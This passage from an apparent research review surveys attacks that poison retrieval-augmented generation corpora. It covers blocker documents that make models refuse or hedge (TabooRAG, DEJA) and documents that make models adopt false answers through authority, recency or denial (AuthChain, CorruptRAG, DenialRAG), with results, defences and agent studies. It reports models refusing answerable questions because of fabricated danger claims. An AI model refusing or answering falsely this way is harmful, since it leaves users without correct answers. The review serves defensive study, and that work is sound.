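The gibberish and MutedRAG almost always reached the model but seldom influenced it. MutedRAG had jammed the older Llama-3-8B on 74.8 per cent of the same dataset, so newer models appear to have learned to disregard such text. The SafeRAG warning failed mainly because the retriever seldom returned it, not because the models disregarded it. On HotpotQA, where the retriever always returned it, GPT-5.2 refused 87.7 per cent of questions. Screening reduced that rate to zero.

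TabooRAG lost little to screening on Natural Questions and MS MARCO and more on HotpotQA:

| Dataset | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2, after screening | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, after screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 76.3% | 73.1% | 64.4% | 60.0% |
| MS MARCO | 68.5% | 67.8% | 59.6% | 58.9% |
| HotpotQA | 94.5% | 76.0% | 61.1% | 51.5% |

Its average across all nine models and three datasets was 66.2 per cent without screening and 62.1 per cent with it. GPT-5.2 classified 508 of the 600 questions as far from any sensitive subject.

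The 94.5 per cent rate for GPT-5.2 on HotpotQA is less alarming than it looks, because the model was already refusing most of the questions before any documents were planted. Like Shafran and colleagues, the researchers excluded those questions from the rate. Including them would raise it to 98.5 per cent, and the two figures together imply that GPT-5.2 had answered no more than about a third of the questions from the clean corpus.

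GPT-5.2 still refused to answer 77.8 per cent of Natural Questions queries after the researchers added every document known to contain the answer to the retrieved set. This is plausible because a blocker that calls the bridge's opening date confidential does not dispute the date, so another source for the date does not rebut it. A second check, in which GPT-5.2 reviewed whether the retrieved documents supported a refusal, lowered the refusal rate only from 76.3 to 75.9 per cent. The blocker was among those documents and supported the refusal.

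Adding a safety-focused prompt to the target system had mixed effects on TabooRAG's success rate on Natural Questions. The rate rose from 61.6 to 81.0 per cent with Llama-3-8B and from 64.4 to 74.8 per cent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, barely changed with GPT-5.2, and fell from 69.3 to 56.8 per cent with Qwen3.5-35B. Such a prompt may therefore make jamming easier, and a developer would have to test it on their particular model to find out.

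### Whether models refuse for the same reasons

TabooRAG's documents transferred between models far better than the gibberish had. Li and colleagues attribute this to what they call alignment homogeneity. They argue that developers train their models to avoid similar categories of harm, so if one model treats a document as a reason to refuse, others will too. The gibberish had no meaning that a second model could interpret in the same way.

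The planted documents also work on models other than the one they were prepared on, which fits this account. When the researchers prepared documents on each of the nine models and planted them in systems running the other eight, the systems refused to answer between 42 and 85 per cent of questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Documents prepared on Llama-3-8B, a small model, made GPT-5.2 refuse 83.3 per cent of them.

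The researchers also tested whether the planted documents blocked answers to the same questions in different models. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa averaged 0.25 over pairs of models, well outside the range of −0.02 to 0.02 produced by randomly reshuffling the outcomes. They then predicted each model's outcomes from those of models in other families. The predictions ranked a blocked question above an unblocked one about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

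Shared vocabulary in the planted documents does not explain the pattern. Within a single dataset and model, a predictor based on the words in the question and blocker did no better than chance, while one based on the other models' outcomes did much better. Shared retrieval failures cannot be the whole explanation either, because the overlap remained among questions for which the retriever had returned the blocker.

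This evidence shows that the models share a vulnerability, but it is weaker evidence that they share criteria for refusing. Some fabricated documents may be more believable than others to any reader, and word counts would not measure that difference. Agreement between the models was also limited, with a kappa of 0.25. The internal activations of five open-weight models support shared criteria more directly. TabooRAG's documents moved the activations towards the pattern that separates refusals from ordinary replies, while the older attacks on the more capable models mostly left the activations near the pattern for harmless requests.

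The type of danger that successful blockers cited depended on the question. They relied more on physical harm in MS MARCO, which contains many practical questions, including medical ones, and more often invoked privacy or legal restrictions in HotpotQA, whose questions are mostly about particular people and things.

### Fluent replies that answer nothing

An operator who counts refusals would notice a sudden rise in them. DEJA, an attack described in *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), is designed to cause soft failures instead. In the paper's example, a system is asked about the origin of the song "Hotel California". It discusses the song but avoids any specific answer, citing disagreements or ambiguities fabricated in the planted document.

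The researchers had a language model give each reply an Answer Utility Score based on whether the reply resolves the question, how specific its facts are, and how much of it is new information rather than background or padding. A reply in the lowest range counted as a hard failure, in effect a refusal, and one in a range above that as a soft failure. Matching words against the correct answer would miss a soft failure that mentions the right names and dates.

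For each of three datasets they used 100 questions that the clean system answered substantively. Each attack could plant one document per question.

| Model | Natural Questions, soft (hard) | FiQA, soft (hard) | HotpotQA, soft (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92.3% (1.0%) | 98.5% (0%) | 79.9% (13.7%) |
| Llama-2-13B | 88.2% (1.9%) | 97.8% (0%) | 82.1% (14.5%) |
| Mistral-7B | 81.8% (0%) | 94.4% (0%) | 82.1% (4.5%) |

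By the same scoring, the optimised blockers of Shafran and colleagues made Llama-2-7B give vague replies (soft failures) to 39.0 per cent of Natural Questions queries and refuse to answer (hard failures) another 33.3 per cent. DEJA, by contrast, produced almost only vague replies.

FiQA, a set of questions about personal finance, seems to draw vague answers. The older blockers caused soft failures on 68 to 77 per cent of its questions, about twice their rate on Natural Questions, so DEJA's near-perfect figures on FiQA are partly due to the subject. The scoring also favours DEJA, because Zhang and colleagues used the same utility score to choose the wording of their documents and to measure the result. They checked the score against the judgements of four graduate students and other language models, which makes it more credible but doesn't remove the advantage.

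The main results come from models released in 2023. The researchers report that the documents also worked on GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, though they describe these tests as limited in scale. It is still unknown how often a current flagship model would fail this way.

Refusal detectors miss these replies because the replies do not decline anything. A standard refusal classifier flagged almost none of them. It apparently missed even the HotpotQA replies whose utility scores fell in the refusal range, though that range may instead include useless replies that are not refusals. Filtering the documents worked little better. Perplexity separated planted documents from genuine ones barely better than chance on Natural Questions and somewhat better on HotpotQA. On FiQA, it pointed in the wrong direction because the planted text was more predictable than the genuine text.

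A detector that scored usefulness would catch more soft failures, but it would also flag justified hedging. If historians disagree about when the bridge opened, a careful reply that doesn't commit to a year may score as low as a vague reply caused by a planted document. Users also have difficulty telling the two apart, and will probably blame gaps in the corpus.

Retrieving more documents did not weaken the readable attacks, although it had weakened the gibberish ones. Raising the number from four to ten barely changed DEJA's success rate on the Llama-2 models and increased it on Mistral from 85.6 to 92.2 per cent. TabooRAG's success on Natural Questions also generally grew with the number of documents, because a longer list was more likely to include the blocker. Retrieving more sources therefore gives little protection against readable blockers if the model reads them all together.

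### What each blocker gives as a reason

The experiments differ in the reason that the planted text offers for not answering:

| Blocker | Apparent reason for not answering |
|---|---|
| Optimised gibberish | None that a reader could identify |
| Readable documents by GPT-4-Turbo | Missing information, danger or risk of falsehood, in separate versions |
| MutedRAG | Danger, through a harmful request |
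| SafeRAG warning | Distorted sources, with an instruction to refuse |
| TabooRAG | Danger, through a fabricated risk |
| DEJA | Mainly conflict or ambiguity among sources |

When Shafran and colleagues optimised blockers, they used the three reasons from the readable blockers only as targets for the search. The resulting text contained no arguments for those reasons, and the choice of target made little consistent difference to the rates.

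The documents that GPT-4-Turbo wrote are a better test because they had to give reasons for not answering. Those aimed at missing information jammed more questions than those aimed at danger in all 24 combinations of model, retriever and dataset. On Llama-2-13B with one retriever, for example, the rates on Natural Questions were 42 and 16 per cent. The comparison favoured missing information, however, because the system's instructions already listed it as grounds for saying "I don't know", and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes declined to write the documents about danger.

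It may not be clear from the reply alone which reason the model acted on. Li and colleagues gave their target systems a similar instruction, and many of the replies that TabooRAG produced were just "I don't know", as if the information were missing. When the researchers removed the instruction in 212 such cases, leaving the question and documents unchanged, the model refused explicitly in 206. They conclude that the model had mostly been refusing on protective grounds, using the wording its instructions supplied. An operator who took those replies literally would look for a gap in the corpus, even though the corpus contained the answer.

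DEJA comes closest to using contradiction to keep a system from answering, but it chooses among six approaches depending on the question, and its headline rates combine all six. Its documents can also state that sources conflict instead of supplying a conflicting claim. In the bridge case, such a document would call the records inconsistent rather than give Y. None of the three papers measures how often a system refuses when the planted document only supplies a conflicting claim.

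There is some reason to expect that planting a contradictory document would seldom make a system refuse or hedge. Cautious decision rules can call for giving no answer when sources simply contradict each other, but most of the models that Schuster and colleagues tested picked a side even without grounds for preferring either claim.

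## Experiments that plant a false claim for the model to adopt

Most models choose one answer when documents conflict, so an attacker can try to make them choose a false one. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, plants a document that supports that answer, and succeeds if the system gives it. Researchers have tested this mostly on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, usually with 100 questions from each.

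Four attacks have become the usual comparisons. They differ in how the planted document handles the evidence for the true answer, X.

| Attack | How the document supports Y | Habit of the model it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | States Y as a fact | Answering from any retrieved text that addresses the question directly |
| AuthChain | Credits Y to an institution | Trusting a named authority without checking that it said so |
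| CorruptRAG | Presents Y as newer than X | Preferring recent information |
| DenialRAG | Names X and gives a reason to reject it | Accepting a ready-made explanation of a conflict |

These habits help users when the sources are trustworthy. The four designs overlap, so the success rate of one attack does not cleanly measure one habit. AuthChain's documents carry recent dates, CorruptRAG's mention X and call it outdated, and DenialRAG's cite an official record.

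### PoisonedRAG, with five texts and with one

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) started this line of research with *PoisonedRAG*. They designed each planted text so that the retriever would return it and the model would give the false answer from that text alone. They planted five such texts per question in systems that retrieved five texts. With PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, the attack succeeded on 97 per cent of questions from Natural Questions, 99 per cent from HotpotQA and 91 per cent from MS MARCO.

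The headline figures come from trials on a 2023 model. Nearly everything it read was planted, so it had little evidence for X to weigh. When the system retrieved 50 texts, about a tenth of them planted, the rate on HotpotQA fell to 41 per cent.

Later researchers reran the attack with a single planted text, which better shows the effect of bare assertion. Three papers reported success rates of 52, 44 and 33 per cent on Natural Questions with GPT-4o. The lowest figure comes from *DenialRAG*, which kept only questions that the system answered correctly before the planting. The same trial gave 55 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 46 per cent for GPT-5.5, so the attack still works on newer models.

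### Borrowed authority

*One Shot Dominance* (2025) introduced AuthChain, which plants one document that addresses every part of the question and attributes the false claim to an institution. Its average success rate across six models was 87.0 per cent on HotpotQA, 81.5 per cent on MS MARCO and 77.8 per cent on Natural Questions. PoisonedRAG's success rates with one planted text were 22 to 37 percentage points lower.

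A separate test examined whether a false document that looks authoritative can outweigh a majority of correct ones. The researchers took 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without documents and prepared two false documents for each. The plain version was a genuine page with the answer changed, and the other added signs of authority. They then increased the share of correct documents.

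| Model | Plain, half the documents correct | Authority, half correct | Plain, three quarters correct | Authority, three quarters correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37.6% | 71.7% | 7.6% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4 | 41.1% | 55.4% | 16.8% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o | 17.9% | 55.5% | 2.5% | 46.1% |

The bridge case has three correct documents for each false one. At that ratio, GPT-4o almost never adopted false claims that were stated plainly, but it adopted nearly half of those backed by an institution. The institution may not account for the whole difference, because the rewriting also added a recent date and fitted the text more closely to the question. In the earlier work on real web pages, scientific references did little to persuade models. Perhaps an institution vouching for one specific fact is more persuasive than references scattered through an argument, or perhaps the date and the closer fit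 explain much of the effect.

### Newer information

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes CorruptRAG, which also plants one text per question. The version that later papers use succeeded on 85 to 89 per cent of questions with GPT-4o, depending on the dataset, and on 95 to 97 per cent with GPT-4o-mini. Retrieving 30 texts instead of five made little difference.

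Adding correct information to the retrieved set also did little against CorruptRAG. On Natural Questions it cut the attack's success rate only from 95 to 81 per cent, compared with a drop from 69 to 14 for one-text PoisonedRAG. The difference makes sense. If a document claims that older sources give X and newer ones give Y, a reader who believes it will expect to find more sources for X, whereas a document that merely asserts Y does not account for them.

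Zhang and colleagues also had a language model screen the texts for embedded instructions. The screen caught 95 per cent of texts that told a model what to answer but only 10 per cent of CorruptRAG's, and it wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean texts. CorruptRAG's texts therefore belong with planted evidence, and filters that look for commands are likely to miss most of them.

### Naming the true answer in order to deny it

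The *DenialRAG* trial, published in August 2026, tested the idea that a planted document works better if it mentions the correct answer and explains it away. An attacker might instead expect the mention to remind the model of what it already knows. In the trial, the attacker can plant one document of at most 100 words in a system that retrieves five.

The researchers compared DenialRAG with four other attacks, using eight models from Mistral, Meta, OpenAI and DeepSeek. The other attacks were PoisonedRAG (with one text), AuthChain, CorruptRAG and PIA-direct. PIA-direct injects text that works more like an instruction than like evidence. The table gives success rates averaged over the three datasets.

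| Model | PoisonedRAG | AuthChain | PIA-direct | CorruptRAG | DenialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 85% | 49% | 77% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | 79% | 87% | 72% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 73% | 87% | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-5-mini | 47% | 60% | 88% | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 52% | 45% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 63% | 94% | 84% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 38% | 55% | 79% | 40% |
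| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43% | 44% | 37% | 52% | 52% |

No attack worked best on every model. DenialRAG was clearly the most effective only on Mistral-7B, the smallest model in the trial. The blunt injection worked most often on GPT-5.2, and the claim of newer information worked most often on GPT-5.5. An operator who tested GPT-5.5 against DenialRAG alone would find that it adopts the planted answer 40 per cent of the time, but with CorruptRAG it does so twice as often.

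To find out which part of the document mattered, the researchers removed or changed one part at a time and reran the attack on four of the models.

| Version of the document | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 79.0% | 76.8% | 70.2% |
| One-sentence denial of X | 75.8% | 73.5% | 62.8% |
| Correction that does not name X | 70.8% | 70.2% | 58.5% |
| Without the question's key terms | 69.5% | 67.2% | 59.0% |
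| Denial moved to the end | 65.0% | 67.8% | 57.2% |
| No denial, only Y | 58.5% | 64.2% | 52.0% |

Removing the denial caused the largest drop on every dataset, averaging 17.1 points, while a single sentence of denial kept most of the effect. The researchers think naming X ties the rejection to the answer the model would otherwise give. The row without key terms is harder to interpret because the retriever is also less likely to return a document that lacks them.

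Adding clean documents did little to weaken the attack on the two small models tested. Mistral-7B gave Y on 87 per cent of Natural Questions when it read only the planted document, and on 93 per cent when 19 clean documents were added. Llama-3.1-8B went from 86 to 83 per cent. The planted document's success rate stayed between 89 and 95 per cent in all five positions, even though Llama-3.1-8B gave the first document so much weight in Yang and colleagues' summarising tasks. That bias may affect short factual answers less than summaries.

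### Five defences

The researchers also tried five published defences on six of the models. Paraphrase rewords the question before the search. InstructRAG tells the model to be sceptical of what it retrieves. TrustRAG filters out passages that appear inconsistent with the model's knowledge or with the other passages. RobustRAG answers separately from small groups of passages and takes a vote, and AstuteRAG has the model reconcile the passages with its own knowledge. DenialRAG had the following success rates under each defence, again averaged over the datasets.

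| Model | No defence | Paraphrase | InstructRAG | TrustRAG | RobustRAG | AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 90% | 81% | 87% | 56% | 24% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 78% | 79% | 51% | 26% | 48% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85% | 76% | 48% | 49% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 61% | 20% | 41% | 14% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 60% | 22% | 41% | 20% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 52% | 46% | 23% | 26% | 7% | 51% |

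RobustRAG did best on five of the six models, but AstuteRAG clearly outperformed it on GPT-5.2. AstuteRAG is the least predictable of the five defenses. It nearly eliminated the attack on GPT-5.2, but it did little on GPT-5-mini, from the same company, and made almost no difference on DeepSeek-V4-flash. Its success depends on what information the model has from training and whether the model favors that information over a confidently worded document, and both vary between models.

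The ranking of the defences also depended on the attack. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini, InstructRAG cut the success rate of PIA-direct from 86 to 25 per cent, but DenialRAG still succeeded 46 per cent of the time and CorruptRAG 41 per cent. Scepticism seems to work better against a bare instruction than against a document that includes reasons.

Part of the attacks' remaining success may come from the questions or the scoring rather than from persuasion. On HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, all five attacks still succeeded between 34 and 39 per cent of the time under RobustRAG, whether the document asserted, cited, updated or denied. If the document's wording were responsible, the rates should differ more.

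The trial measured only how often Y appeared, so it is unclear how many of the blocked attacks ended in a correct answer. *One Shot Dominance* did measure accuracy. With AstuteRAG as the defence, GPT-4o gave Y on 40 per cent of HotpotQA questions after an AuthChain attack, down from 88 per cent without a defence. But it gave the right answer on only 52 per cent, compared with 79 per cent when nobody had planted anything.

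### Mentioning the false answer and endorsing it

Most of these rates come from substring matching, which counts an attack as successful if the string Y appears anywhere in the reply. The reply "one source gives Y, but this appears to be wrong" therefore counts as a successful attack, although it is arguably the best reply.

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, measured how much this matters. They planted one PoisonedRAG text per question, saved the replies, and scored the same replies twice, by substring and with GPT-4o-mini judging whether the reply endorsed Y. Their main model was Llama-3-8B. These are the results for 100 Natural Questions:

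| Defence | Replies containing Y | Replies endorsing Y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 42 |
| Instruction to be cautious | 70 | 55 |
| KeywordAgg (adapted from RobustRAG) | 42 | 20 |
| TrustRAG | 46 | 7 |

TrustRAG is clearly better than KeywordAgg when measured by endorsement, although KeywordAgg looks slightly better by substring. The two measures differed more on HotpotQA, where TrustRAG reduced the number of replies that the judge found to endorse Y from 35 to 11, while the number containing Y stayed at 60. The judge was uncertain about another nine replies without TrustRAG and ten with it, so the 11 is not a count of all unsafe replies. The instruction to be cautious worsened the results on both measures.

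The HotpotQA result was a tie because TrustRAG removed Y from 20 replies and introduced it into 20 others. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs and confirmed that 16 of the removals were real. Only six of the 20 introductions endorsed Y, while the other 14 mentioned it to question or reject the planted evidence.

Some strings also appear in replies when there is no attack. Even with a clean corpus, the instruction to be cautious lowered the number of HotpotQA replies containing Y by 13, so at least 13 of the 100 replies generated without that instruction must have contained it. Such matches could account for some of the attacks that appeared to succeed against RobustRAG.

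Zou and colleagues checked substring matching against their own reading of the replies and found the results close enough. For GPT-4, substring matching gave a success rate of 97 per cent and their reading gave 92. But they planted five texts per question, and a model that reads almost nothing but planted text has little reason to mention the false answer and then reject it. The two measures diverge when only one document is planted among genuine ones, which is the setting where later papers used substring matching.

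Substring matching can also miss answers that are worded differently, as *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) points out. *PURPOSE* (2026) notes that a stricter variant, which also requires X to be absent, overlooks hedged replies and cases where Y contains X. Model judges also make mistakes, though perhaps fewer. In *ToxicRAG*, a judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 285 of 300 replies.

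*Logic Hijacking of RAG* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted an attack as successful only if the system retrieved the planted document and a judge found that the reply endorsed the false claim. The study used Llama-3.1-8B with five retrieved documents, as did one arm of the *DenialRAG* trial, so the two sets of averages can be compared.

| Attack | Substring, *DenialRAG* | Judged, Zhao and colleagues |
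|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, one text | 53% | 27% |
| AuthChain | 79% | 51% |
| PIA | 87% | 51% |
| CorruptRAG | 72% | 58% |

The questions and planted documents were not identical, so scoring may not explain the whole gap. Still, CorruptRAG moves from third place to first. Zhao and colleagues' own attack, which also presents Y as an update, reached 82 per cent on two datasets and 40 per cent on MS MARCO.

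DenialRAG's figures come from substring matching and have not been checked by a judge, though they may need that check more than most. The planted document contains both the correct and the false answer, so a model that isn't fooled by it has good reason to discuss both. Substring matching would count that reply as a successful attack. Some of the 17 points credited to the denial could come from such replies, and only rescoring would show how many.

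### Whether stronger models resist

*DenialRAG* divides its models into a cheaper group (the first four in its table) and a frontier group (the other four). Every attack was less successful on the frontier group, but the size of the drop varied widely between attacks.

| Attack | Cheaper models | Frontier models | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenialRAG | 83.5% | 53.2% | 30.3 |
| AuthChain | 73.9% | 49.3% | 24.6 |
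| PIA-direct | 77.8% | 57.8% | 20.0 |
| PoisonedRAG | 54.7% | 42.8% | 11.9 |
| CorruptRAG | 76.5% | 64.7% | 11.8 |

They suggest that a model that has learned the correct answer can check a denial against it. If the document says that X was never right, but the model learned in training that it was, the model can reject the document. A claim that X is out of date is harder to reject this way, because the training data doesn't cover later changes. This explanation is plausible for a company's chief executive or a dosage guideline. It is weaker for the year a bridge opened, which later events cannot change, although a historian could still correct the record.

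Newer models from the same company were not consistently less vulnerable either. DenialRAG succeeded on 52 per cent of questions with GPT-4o, 69 per cent with GPT-5.2 and 40 per cent with GPT-5.5. CorruptRAG succeeded less often with GPT-4o, a model from 2024 (46 per cent), than with GPT-5.2 (84 per cent) or GPT-5.5 (79 per cent).

Even that comparison is shaky, because results for the same model vary more between papers than results vary between models. AuthChain's average success rate on GPT-4o was 84 per cent in the paper that introduced it and 52 per cent in the *DenialRAG* rerun. For CorruptRAG, the figures are 87 and 46 per cent. The reruns used only questions that the system had answered correctly, which could lower the rate. The rate could also fall if a rival's version of an attack is less carefully made than the original.

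No model in these trials resisted all the attacks. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-flash resisted best, but the strongest attack still worked on each of them about half the time. The trials included no Claude or Gemini models, which is a limitation because Claude models were among the most resistant to false documents in the experiments without an attacker.

### How far the tests resemble real use

The attacker in all these experiments knows the question in advance, but AuthChain worked almost as well when the questions were reworded (its success rate fell from 81 to 79 per cent for GPT-4o on Natural Questions). It worked less well when three rounds of related conversation came before the question, and people who use assistants often arrive at a question that way. On GPT-3.5, the rate fell from 90 to 61 per cent on HotpotQA and by 17 to 20 points on the other datasets. The researchers suspect that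 the conversation itself supplied some evidence for X.

The questions also have short, fixed answers, which makes scoring easy. A request for advice or a comparison gives the attacker a less definite target, and the results provide little evidence about whether one document could bias the reply.

Corpus size is a less serious concern in these experiments than how little relevant evidence reaches the model. The standard collections hold millions of texts, and PoisonedRAG, with five planted texts per question, still had a 95 per cent success rate on Natural Questions when Zou and colleagues used a Wikipedia collection of 21 million. Zhang and colleagues examined 50 questions from Natural Questions and found that most had fewer than three relevant texts among the five retrieved. In the bridge case the planted document appears alongside three good ones, but in these trials it often appeared with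 only one or two.

A planted document is almost certain to be retrieved when similarity to the query is the only criterion, and AuthChain's documents ranked among the top five for 91 to 98 per cent of questions. A search engine that also ranks pages by reputation would presumably return fewer planted documents. In the *DenialRAG* test with up to 20 documents, the researchers placed the planted one in the context themselves, so its results measure only persuasion. When Zou and colleagues tried their five texts on an early agent that wrote its own queries, the success rates fell to between 52 and 72 per cent.

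## Experiments with agents that can keep searching

Agents newer than the one Zou and colleagues tested can run dozens of searches before they answer. An agent that finds a document giving Y for the bridge can look for others, three of which give X. But the ability to search more helps only if the agent keeps searching after seeing the planted claim, finds evidence against it, and answers from that evidence. Experiments published in 2026 found failures at each of these steps.

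### One false article above the true ones

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, tested agents in four invented versions of the web. These contained 15,476 articles on 77 sites about laws, companies and studies that do not exist, so what the models had learned in training was little help. The researchers also dropped any question that GPT-5 answered correctly without searching in at least two of four attempts. Six OpenAI models each answered the remaining 587 questions ten times per condition. For up to 100 rounds, the agents could run searches, which returned ten titles with short extracts, and open full articles. The researchers warned the agents that some sources were unreliable and told them to compare several.

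In the second condition, one false article appeared at the top of the first search results, and nothing else changed. In the paper's example, four articles give the maximum penalty under an invented law as $2.5 million, while the false one gives $8.7 million and attributes the lower figure to an earlier draft. CorruptRAG and DenialRAG use the same tactic.

| Model | Correct, ordinary results | Correct, one false article added |
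|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The other two models, o4-mini and o1-mini, answered almost nothing correctly in either condition.

People using the same search tool answered 98 per cent of questions correctly without the false article and 93 per cent with it. This shows that the questions were answerable, but the sample was only 50 questions from one world. The participants also seem to have seen each question in both conditions, so some may have remembered an answer from the first time.

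The false article hardly changed how much the agents searched. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls (searches and articles opened) per question without it and 6.61 with it. In one failure that the researchers call representative, GPT-4o ran a single search, read the top article and gave the false figure with 90 per cent confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure. The agents' stated confidence generally stayed high while their accuracy fell sharply, so it would not have helped a user spot the wrong answers.

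Shah and Ozgur report only accuracy, so GPT-5's drop of 46.9 points does not show how often it deferred to the false article. Some of the drop may have come from refusals or unrelated errors. They suspect that agents trust the top result because of its position, but they never placed the false article lower in the results, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of position from that of content.

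### A direct claim against scattered records

*DRNoise* (2026) is a benchmark of 100 research tasks in which no true document states the answer, so the agent has to put it together from records. One task asks which supplier held a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The agent must match vendor codes to names, check when certificates expire, and compare scheduled with actual arrivals. A second set of records, from accounts and gate logs, leads to the same supplier. The planted document is a short trade-press review that names a different supplier.

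The agents could search up to 100 times, and each search returned extracts from five documents. The researchers ran every task with and without the planted document and defined a measure called conditional deference:

conditional deference = |C ∩ D| / |C|

C is the set of tasks that the agent answers correctly from the clean corpus, and D is the set on which it gives the planted answer once the document is there. In one run, GPT-5.4 answered 81 tasks correctly from the clean corpus and switched to the planted answer on 68 of them, a conditional deference of 84.0 per cent. The measure excludes tasks that the agent could not do anyway. These are the averages over three runs:

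| Model | Correct, clean corpus | Correct, one document planted | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

MiMo and GPT-5.4 did equally well on the clean corpus but differed by 16 points in deference, so skill at research does not predict resistance to planted evidence. Qwen3-32B lost few points only because its score on the clean corpus was already low.

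Ten of the tasks have yes-or-no answers, so any wrong answer to them matches the planted one. These tasks do not explain the result, because GPT-5.4's conditional deference in the single run would still be at least 87 per cent without them. GPT-5.4's accuracy also fell sharply in a different research framework, MiroFlow, from 70 to 22 per cent. When the researchers replaced the retriever with keyword search, GPT-5.4 solved only 23 tasks from the clean corpus, and it gave the planted answer on all 23 after they planted the conflicting evidence.

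GPT-5.4's conditional deference was 84.0 per cent when the planted claim was presented as coming from a trade publication, and fell to 54.3 per cent when it was presented as an anonymous forum post. Presenting the claim as an official audit report, a more authoritative source, did not raise deference above the trade publication level (82.7 per cent).

### Why a larger search budget may not help

GPT-5.4 searched less when the planted document was present, averaging 4.5 searches per task compared with 7.1 on the clean corpus. The share of runs in which it retrieved every record of at least one route fell from 45 to 16 per cent.

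*DRNoise* includes a mathematical model of this behaviour. It defines a refutation as a set of true records that rules out the planted answer. Suppose the agent has seen the planted claim. Let r be the probability that it retrieves a refutation before it stops, δ₀ the probability that it gives the planted answer if it has not retrieved one, and δ₁ the probability that it does so even though it has. Then

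P(deference) = (1 − r) δ₀ + r δ₁

The first term covers cases where the agent fails to find counter-evidence, and the second covers cases where it finds some but fails to use it. Suppose an agent retrieves a refutation half the time. If it always defers without one and defers a fifth of the time with one, it would defer in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60 per cent of cases.

To analyse r, the model divides the path to a refutation into m stages. For the false supplier, the stages might be linking its name to a vendor code, finding its shipments, and finding one that arrived late. At each unresolved stage the agent may stop, with probability s. In the simplest case that the paper constructs, every further search completes one stage, an agent that stops early gives the planted answer, and an agent that completes all the stages answers correctly. It gets through all m stages with probability (1 − s)^m,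 so

P(deference) = 1 − (1 − s)^m

With s = 0.2 and m = 3, the agent completes the path with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and defers in the other 48.8 per cent of cases. It stops early only when it has a ready-made answer to give, so it scores 100 per cent on the clean corpus, and a test without planted documents would not reveal the weakness.

The formula does not include the search budget. This agent needs four searches, one that returns the planted document and three for the stages. A larger budget leaves the deference rate at 48.8 per cent, because in those cases the agent answers before using the extra searches. The rate falls to 14.3 per cent if the chance of stopping, s, is lowered to 0.05, and to 20 per cent if s stays at 0.2 but there is only one stage.

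A larger budget has some value if searches can fail. Let p be the probability that a further search completes a stage. With an unlimited budget, the probability of reaching a refutation in this version of the model is

((1 − s)p / (s + (1 − s)p))^m

For s = 0.2, m = 3 and p = 0.5, this is 29.6 per cent. Three further searches would give 6.4 per cent and ten would give 29.3 per cent, so nearly all the benefit comes from the first ten. The paper proves that these values are lower bounds on r for more complicated agents, if s is the highest chance of stopping at any point and p is the lowest chance of progress.

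The researchers did not estimate s, p or m from real agents, so the model shows how deference can arise but not how much of GPT-5.4's deference comes from stopping. One experiment suggests that the length of the path matters. When the researchers replaced one of the two routes with a report that stated the true answer directly, GPT-5.4's accuracy after the planting rose from 12 to 63 per cent, and its conditional deference fell from 84.0 to 35.8 per cent. It still deferred on 29 of the 81 tasks, even though one document now gave the right answer.

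### Evidence found but not used

After the false summary was planted, GPT-5.4 retrieved it on every task, along with at least one true record. But one record is seldom enough to answer a question, and GPT-5.4 retrieved a complete route on only ten of the 68 tasks where it switched to the planted answer. It probably had enough evidence more often than that. On the clean corpus it answered 81 tasks correctly but retrieved a complete route on only 45 of them, so partial routes must often have been enough.

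The researchers read three of the failed runs closely. In the first, GPT-5.4 stopped after two searches, when the records it had retrieved still fit both the true and the false answer. In the second, it had to find a branch that met several conditions. It named the planted branch even though it had retrieved a record showing that the branch's battery was under maintenance when the question required it to be online. In the third, it searched nine times, compared with five on the clean corpus. By the seventh search, it had records that identified the right supplier and showed that the planted one had delivered a shipment 36 minutes late. The ninth search returned the late delivery again, but GPT-5.4 still named the planted supplier.

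The third run would still have failed with more searching. GPT-5.4 can weigh such evidence, though. When the researchers gave it all the records at once, with no searching, it answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly despite the false summary and deferred on only eight. Those 91 must include at least 59 of the 68 tasks on which it had switched. The test also changed the form of the task, so some of the improvement may not come from having complete evidence.

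Instructions to verify made a large difference when they were specific:

| Instruction added for GPT-5.4 | Correct, one document planted | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 84.0% |
| Check the answer against the evidence | 28% | 69.1% |
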